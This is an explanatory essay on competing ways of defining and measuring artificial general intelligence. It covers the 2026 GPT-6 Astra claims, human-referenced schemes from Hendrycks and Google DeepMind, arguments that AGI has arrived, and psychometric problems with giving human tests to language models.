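# Measuring Machine Intelligence: Comparison with People or a Count of Tasks

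## What is being measured when a machine is called generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a discussion of automated military operations, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use from about 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal, but they disagree on what would count as reaching it, as do the researchers who have proposed tests for it. Some tests measure whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and others measure whether it can hold a job or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

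### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to scrutinize Huang's claim, though it does not make the claim false.

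Neither man named a test for general intelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The Next Web reports that he relied on OpenAI's phrase for such systems, "generally smarter than humans", which is hard to apply as a definition. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools.

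A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must produce something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test is about the jobs people are paid to do. The Society also listed Atari games, the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars, and ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage devised. Marcus and Brundage would take success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

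The comparison did establish that Astra had strong results in several areas that researchers regard as parts of general intelligence, and that its results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark. The Society also separated Astra's achievements from those of OpenAI's other models. This distinction matters because what several systems can do together is not evidence of what any one of them can do. For example, within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it.

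The comparison could not have settled the main question, because the field has no generally accepted test for AGI and so no rule for combining the rows of such a table. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh a model's score in mathematics against the fact that it has never had to make a cup of coffee. The gaps in the evidence are easier to fix. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and it found no direct test of Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

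### What a score stands for

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, like an exam. ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, comes up often in arguments about AGI. Each item gives the model a few examples of patterns in colored squares, and the model has to complete a new pattern of the same kind.

Chollet used colored squares to test flexible reasoning and the ability to pick up a new skill. Psychologists call the trait a test is meant to measure a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers infer it from scores, and the inference can be wrong. Early in 2025 José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggested in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that ARC-AGI might only measure how well a model recognizes images. Older language models had solved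 similar puzzles with high accuracy once someone described the grids in words. If he is right, a low score on the picture version was weak evidence about reasoning.

A score also needs a point of comparison. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test, and the details of how testers collect it matter. ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of Chollet's series, consists of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its staff tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up on a level, the baseline describes the typical successful player, who is presumably a little better at these games than the typical person.

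A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model with memory, tools and instructions during a test. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A score therefore reflects the model and harness together, and a headline that names only the model is incomplete.

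Johnson, objecting to the September claims, told Information Age that a high score on a benchmark can establish strong performance on that benchmark. Calling the system "generally intelligent" requires a construct, and in Johnson's view AGI has no definition stable enough to provide one. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales went further and doubted that there will ever be a single test, because the G stands for "general". Their objection applies equally to anyone who denies that Astra is AGI, since a denial needs a construct too. Johnson seems to accept this, because she rejects the claim for lack of a definition, without pointing to any particular failure by Astra.

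### Two choices in every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide what to compare the machine with.

Machine intelligence is usually measured against people, but the result can depend on which people are chosen. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". ARC Prize takes its baseline from members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. A definition about paid work would naturally compare the machine with people who do that work for a living.

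Intelligence can also be defined without reference to people, as in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their reasoning starts from the IQ test, which scores a person relative to a larger group whose average is set at 100. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the population of machines changes whenever the technology improves, so a machine's relative score would keep shifting even if the machine stayed the same. Some human tests also include memory and arithmetic tasks, which are trivial for a computer and reveal little about its intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that could cover people, dogs, flies and chatbots, so they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goertzel makes the same point more bluntly, calling the human level "an arbitrary point" in a quotation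 in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

The other decision is what to score. One option is mental faculties, which psychologists also score in people. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. They take the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed their own taxonomy of ten faculties, Fortune (2026) reported.

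Another option is to assess finished work instead of faculties. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system does the work or whether anything in it resembles memory or reasoning. Johnson objects that "economically valuable" contains a value judgment, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and whatever else a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has since become vaguer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI.

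A machine's mental faculties are an imperfect guide to the work it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system might do most paid office work using specialized know-how, yet be unable to store new memories. Another might have every faculty of an educated adult and still need years of training before anyone would hire it as a tax accountant.

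The remaining option is to score learning. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that started with a million stored skills would do well on a count of finished tasks but could do badly on this measure. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, makes a similar point in Musser's article when he complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.

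### Sorting the definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers two axes for comparing these definitions. The first is capability, meaning whether a system must be able to *do* tasks out of the box or be able to *learn* them. The second is scope, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper, whose co-authors include the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, also argues for a position of its own, but the axes are useful whether or not one accepts it. Going by their wording, five definitions fit on these axes as follows.

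| Definition | Do or learn | Scope | Place of people in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything (all computable environments) | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Anything humans can do that is important (most paid work) | The system must outperform them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Anything humans can do (mental tasks only) | The system must match a well-educated adult |
| ARC Prize | Learn | Anything humans can do | The system must learn as efficiently as they do |
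| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything important, including useful tasks beyond human ability | The system must come to exceed them at human tasks |

Some of these placements are debatable. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter as stressing ability over adaptability, which puts them in the "do" row. Yet Legg and Hutter guide their agent with rewards, as one does with an animal, and they concede that this makes it hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is. An agent in a strange environment has to learn to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues are also hard to place, since one of the ten abilities they list is the capacity to keep learning new information.

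The definitions on the published map form three clusters, which Goldfeder and colleagues call Adaptive Generalists, Cognitive Mirrors and Economic Engines. These correspond fairly well to scoring learning, faculties and finished work, respectively. The scope axis also helps explain the term's history. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do any human task, including fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to only the economically valuable ones.

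The map still leaves out how well the system has to perform. Breadth and level are separate matters, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out in Musser's article. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this basis, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Whether Astra counts as AGI therefore depends heavily on who is asked. In Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI existed years before Astra. ARC Prize, which defines AGI in terms of learning, called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. Applying the charter's definition would require evidence about most of the paid work in an economy, and the benchmark results OpenAI published at the launch cover only a small part of that work.

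Defenders of comparison with people argue that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural list to check a machine against. Critics answer that tests made for people may measure something else in a machine, and that human ability may not be general. One alternative, task accumulation, drops the single threshold and judges a system by the growing set of specific tasks it performs to a stated standard. Chollet disagrees with Goldfeder's group about whether people should be the standard, but both reject task accumulation because they hold that intelligence lies in how quickly a system gains new skills.

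## The case for measuring machines against people

People are the only example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. This is the starting point for the human reference, the practice of defining or scoring a machine's intelligence by comparison with people. Hendrycks and colleagues build their definition around human abilities for this reason.

Scientists have also studied people for a long time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's taxonomy of ten faculties, which draws on decades of experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. Such research shows which abilities can be separate. People's capacity to learn skills, for example, is partly separate from their capacity to learn facts, which is a good reason to test a machine for both. An engineer who made up a list from scratch would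 lack this evidence and would probably leave out some abilities.

A single example can't show which of its features matter. Humans have general intelligence, but they also sleep, get bored and forget phone numbers. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that the field works from a sample of one and proposes a test of necessity to manage the problem. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it, human or not, could not become competent in some substantial class of domains. This is the right test, but applying it requires a judgment about minds that nobody has observed, so it reduces the problem without removing it.

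Defenders of the human reference need only make the weaker claim that having every human mental ability is sufficient for general intelligence, though it may not be necessary. If people have general intelligence, then a machine that can do everything people do with their minds has it too, whichever of those abilities turn out to be essential. A machine that lags behind people in one faculty has failed to match human generality, as Burnell and colleagues say, but it might still be general in some other way.

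The comparison also has practical advantages. Burnell and colleagues complain that without empirical grounding, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write effective rules. A legislator can understand "better than 70% of adults at reasoning" without knowing anything about the test, which isn't true of most benchmark scores. But a number that is easy to understand will also mislead more people if it is wrong.

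It also helps developers find out what a system lacks. Suppose that two systems both fail to organize a conference. One can't plan, while the other plans well but can't remember what the caterer agreed to last week. A count of finished work would record the same failure for both, so developers need a test of separate abilities to learn what to fix. Burnell and colleagues want to test systems on real work as well, because tests of faculties can explain failures and tests of deployed systems can predict economic effects.

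Another reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for separating intelligence from economic value is that a narrow technology can make a great deal of money, as the iPhone has. This counts against treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly done.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed using factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, and the link with spatial puzzles is weaker, psychologists infer that a distinct memory ability explains the pattern.

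This work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom. Since around 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed this hierarchy, explicitly or implicitly. It is well supported as a description of human abilities, but its groupings come from differences between people and may not hold for machines.

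Hendrycks and colleagues turn the map into a score by dividing each broad ability's 10 points among narrower ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction gets 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2, and planning and adaptation 1 each. The paper describes the task for each narrow ability and gives some examples. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the player has to infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each move. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

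People can grade a model by hand against the descriptions, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the test. This makes the method hard to game and slow to go out of date. But two careful graders can arrive at different scores, a disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues openly accept.

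The third version of the paper, dated December 3, 2025, gives totals of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (2025). The totals vary slightly between versions.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
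| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound; most visual tasks; half of the tasks that combine senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding made-up answers; some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; scanning; parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds; rhythm; music; part of voice quality |
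| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The profile is more informative than the total. Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment. Mathematics and reasoning together contributed thirteen. Long-term storage did not improve. Its tasks include recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the deficit as a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total because a high total can hide a failure like this.

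Hendrycks and colleagues think developers also hide such failures with workarounds, which the researchers call "capability contortions". A model with a large context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, can reread an entire project instead of remembering it. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search tool can make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts without fixing it.

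The "well-educated adult" in the definition is someone who has mastered everything on the list and would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is not the same as having a college degree, and many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgment. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with actual human performance. The criticism is fair, because a score of 57% is hard to interpret without knowing how a group of real adults would score.

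The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% measures a 2025 model, so it would be a mistake to use it to judge how far AI is from AGI in late 2026.

### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Google DeepMind had already proposed a human comparison in 2023, called Levels of AGI, which ranked systems against skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd summarizes the levels: "competent AGI" beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert AGI" beats the 90th, and "superintelligent" systems beat everyone. The scheme placed the language models of the time at "emerging", below competent, and according to Todd it kept them there in a 2025 update.

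The reason to compare machines with skilled people is that employers don't fill jobs with people chosen at random. In the 2026 taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues instead propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. They want to cover the range of human ability but also include knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling.

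The choice of comparison group could change how a model is judged. A model that drafts contracts better than nine in ten adults may still be worse at it than most lawyers, so it could do well against the 2026 sample but badly against the skilled people in the 2023 comparison.

Eight of the ten faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and computer commands
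- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

The last two items on the list, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several of the others at once. Burnell and colleagues define all ten by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. When they test memory, for example, they measure how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. They don't look for the separate short-term and long-term stores of the human brain.

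The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks, each of which should isolate a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. They should also vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

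In the second stage, the human sample does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile that shows where the system falls in the range of human performance for each of the ten faculties.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems. A system below the human median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

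If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would exceed the median in all of them. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the real share would be much larger, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one. The standard therefore describes someone with unusually even abilities rather than an average person.

Burnell and colleagues don't settle how to combine results from the tasks within a faculty into one score. An evaluator could simply aggregate the results or use item-response theory, which estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and accounts for each question's difficulty. They also say that researchers still need to show how weakness in a given faculty affects real-world performance. The paper doesn't profile any actual system.

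Tools make the comparison especially awkward. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. They say such cases should be decided test by test, and that human participants should at least get the same tools.

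Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter here because they see search as a workaround that can mask a missing ability. They could therefore disagree with Burnell and colleagues about a model that answers "What did we discuss yesterday?" by looking in a file of saved notes. Burnell and colleagues have the better case if the aim is to predict what the system will do for its users, but Hendrycks and colleagues do if the aim is to find out what its developers still have to build.

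### The competition to build the tests

Good tests already exist for some faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, Google DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties. Submissions were open from March 17 to April 16, with results due on June 1.

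Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-creator zxsimon, describes a farming game in which the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building.

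The model could describe the problem but didn't change its plan, which is the kind of failure a test of faculties is supposed to expose. However, Turn Bench offers only a weak comparison with people. Five human testers found its other set of games, simplified battles between creatures, quite trivial. Five testers are enough to show that a game isn't absurdly hard, but too few to provide the percentiles the protocol needs. zxsimon also concedes that the games don't closely match real work or show stable results across prompts and contexts.

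In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a separate benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. It tests reliability with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The aim is to see whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Repeated testing matters for the cognitive profiles too, because Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a complex task.

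### The argument that models have already matched people

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI had already arrived, using people as the standard of comparison. Erika Johnson of the university has summarized their argument.

They argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or universal expertise, because no person is free of error or has mastered every field. It can't require superintelligence either, and the human brain need not be the only way to achieve it. In their view, it requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

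Chen and colleagues then look for increasingly demanding evidence, as one might when judging a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test. Another San Diego team found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The best language models had reached the first two tiers, and Chen and colleagues conclude that anyone who credits individual humans with general intelligence should credit these models with it too.

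This argument is appealing because it holds machines and people to the same standard. Critics often point out that language models make things up, but nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent because they have false memories and cognitive biases. The argument is weaker when a model's failings are considered together, because even if each one is found in some person, there may be no one who has them all. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person.

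Chen and colleagues also compare machines with people, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten abilities, whereas Chen and colleagues require only enough breadth and depth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether each human ability on the list is necessary, which a better benchmark would not resolve.

Gary Marcus has signed both *A Definition of AGI* and a reply to the *Nature* comment, so his objection can't be to the comparison with people itself. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of that reply, that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't show this. Developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. The Turing test is also open to tricks,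 and they cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges.

They add that the same behavior can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning on that basis. In a more recent study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

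The news study is the more persuasive of these examples because the difference appears in behavior. A tester can detect it by varying the quality of the evidence, without any theory of what happens inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote in the reply that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and they attributed the models' proofs of open mathematical problems mainly to fast search and the recombination of known techniques. Both claims are much harder to maintain after the AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026.

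Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to comparing people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from people, and scientists don't fully understand how human minds work. Engineers built language models, by contrast, and know that they work by statistically predicting text. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence.

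This standard is odd because it would seem to imply that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behavior completely in terms of neurons. Someone can also know that a model predicts text and still know little about how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, one of the four San Diego scholars, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

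Two other replies question the assumptions behind the claim. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. No amount of good performance will persuade a reader who rejects functionalism. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details of the argument but objects more to the question itself. It also notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters because a system could have the broad competence they describe without meeting other researchers' stricter definitions of AGI.

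### Creativity, the body and other omissions

Critics can object that a list of human abilities leaves something out. Creativity is an obvious example, since neither list has a separate entry for it. Burnell and colleagues answer that researchers still disagree about what creativity is and how to measure it. A common definition requires a creative product to be both new and good, but judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field.

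They propose to test the processes that contribute to creativity instead. Their taxonomy lists cognitive flexibility, which includes producing a wide variety of ideas, under executive functions, and it also covers world knowledge and problem solving. Hendrycks and colleagues test something similar by asking a model to list as many uses for a pencil as possible.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Burnell and colleagues included problem solving and social cognition as composites because a system might have the component abilities and still fail to combine them. The same could be true of creativity. A system could do well on flexibility and knowledge without ever producing a worthwhile original idea. Creativity is hard to score, which is a good reason to leave it out of a first version, but that doesn't show that the other scores cover it.

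The two groups treat bodily skill differently. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They list this exclusion among the limitations of their definition. Burnell and colleagues include motor control under generation, but leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed taxonomy because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

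Chen and colleagues defend excluding the body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. His disability did not make him less intelligent, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't require motor skill. Critics can reply that Hawking grew up with a healthy body. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that children begin to learn through touch, movement and imitation, and that this experience grounds their later abstract reasoning.

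The Hawking example shows that an adult can exercise intelligence without much movement, but not that a mind could have developed without a body. Still, how a finished machine developed matters to its score only if it left a gap in what the machine can do, and a good test should be able to find that gap. Excluding the body from the definition also means that a machine could score 100% and still be unable to make a cup of coffee.

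The University of Western Australia's article also argues that human intelligence is collective, because people cooperate and negotiate meaning together. A list of one person's abilities leaves most of this out. Burnell and colleagues test social cognition as a faculty, and Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills, such as recognizing emotions in faces and working out what others believe, across several abilities. Neither measures what a community can achieve over generations. But the person and the language model being compared have both learned from what earlier generations wrote, so the omission doesn't obviously favor either.

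Lists of human abilities can also omit things that machines do and people don't. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They have already made one exception by including "text perception" in their taxonomy. It has no exact human counterpart, because people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it directly. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

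## Why a test made for people may measure something else in a machine

Even a complete list of human abilities would not guarantee a sound comparison, because the tests for those abilities might not work on machines. Someone could strap a heart rate monitor to a robot arm and get a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use this example to criticize giving language models IQ tests, professional exams and personality questionnaires. Without denying that models have intelligence or personality, they argue that a score on a human test is weak evidence about either until someone has checked that the test works on models.

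### How psychologists calibrate a test

Psychologists start designing a test with a theory of how people differ. The Big Five model, for instance, describes personality by five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). They then write items that are each meant to depend on one of these traits in a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

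A sample of that population answers the items. The psychologists then use factor analysis, the technique behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of abilities, to estimate how strongly each item depends on each trait. They replace items that work badly and try again, holding back some of the answers to check that they haven't just fitted the quirks of one sample. They use the test to score individuals and predict their behavior only after these steps.

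When a language model takes the finished test, its score is no longer good evidence of a trait. The scoring key will still produce a profile, but the calibration data came from people, so nobody knows whether the items depend on the same traits in models. The Big Five theory itself may also be unsuitable, because it summarizes differences between people, who have bodies and social lives, and the important differences between models may be of other kinds.

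Sühr and colleagues worry that publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and they mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. Presumably so few human candidates would invent precedents that the examiners never needed to test for it. Passing the exam therefore doesn't show whether a model will invent them.

### The same score from different causes

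Psychologists often describe the link between an item and a trait with a simple equation:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

If the trait's average is set at zero, the intercept is the score of a typical respondent. The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait, and the noise covers everything else that affects the answer. An item with a loading of zero provides no information about the trait.

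A hypothetical test has ten reasoning puzzles, each worth one point. Ignoring noise, a person of average reasoning ability scores 0.5 points per puzzle (the intercept), and each standard deviation of ability above the average adds 0.2 points (the loading). A person one standard deviation above average therefore scores 0.7 points per puzzle, or 7 in total. For models, the intercept is the same, but the loading on reasoning is zero. Each puzzle instead has a loading of 0.2 on familiarity, meaning how closely it resembles the model's training data. A model one standard deviation above average in familiarity also scores 7.

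If the puzzles are replaced with ten equally difficult ones that resemble nothing ever published, the person should score about 7 again. If the model's familiarity falls to −2, the model gets 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.1 points per puzzle, or 1 in total. This difference between the person and the model could not be seen in the original totals.

A test with measurement invariance would not have this problem. Sühr and colleagues take their definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

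F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, g is the group a respondent belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they are in. If people of average reasoning ability score 5 and models of the same ability score 3, the test is not invariant.

To check for invariance, researchers usually test whether the items group into the same factors in both populations, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a comparison of average scores is uninterpretable until the test has passed the intercept check or, for rating scales, an equivalent one. A claim that a model has greater reasoning ability than 70% of adults seems to need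 at least as much support.

This standard may be too strict, since tests often fail it across human groups as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, borrows a survey index that is not invariant across human cultures, and Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. Even changing a test's language can change how difficult its items are. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant shifts in difficulty relative to English in two language-model benchmarks, affecting 48.3% of the items tested in MGSM, a set of math problems, and 31.8% of those tested in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

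A failure of invariance doesn't prove that two groups have nothing in common. The size of the mismatch matters, and between people and language models it can be very large.

### Language models and personality questionnaires

The most detailed evidence comes from personality tests. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues examine the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" from a standard Big Five questionnaire. This item should depend on open-mindedness and little else. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and the next highest was 0.22, on neuroticism. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, almost the same as the 0.24 on neuroticism. Based on the squared loadings, open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

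A weakness of this comparison is that repeated runs of one model differ only through the randomness in how it chooses words, so there is little reason to expect stable differences in personality between them. GPT-4 answered 18 of the 60 items identically every time, so the researchers had to drop them. They concede that treating one model as a population is debatable.

Another finding doesn't depend on that choice. Good questionnaires contain opposite items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer reverses the answers to calm items, so that a 5 counts as a 1. A respondent who gives the same answer to everything then looks perfectly average:

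| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism total after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Average person | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Model that always agrees | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Model that always disagrees | 1 | 1 | 6 |

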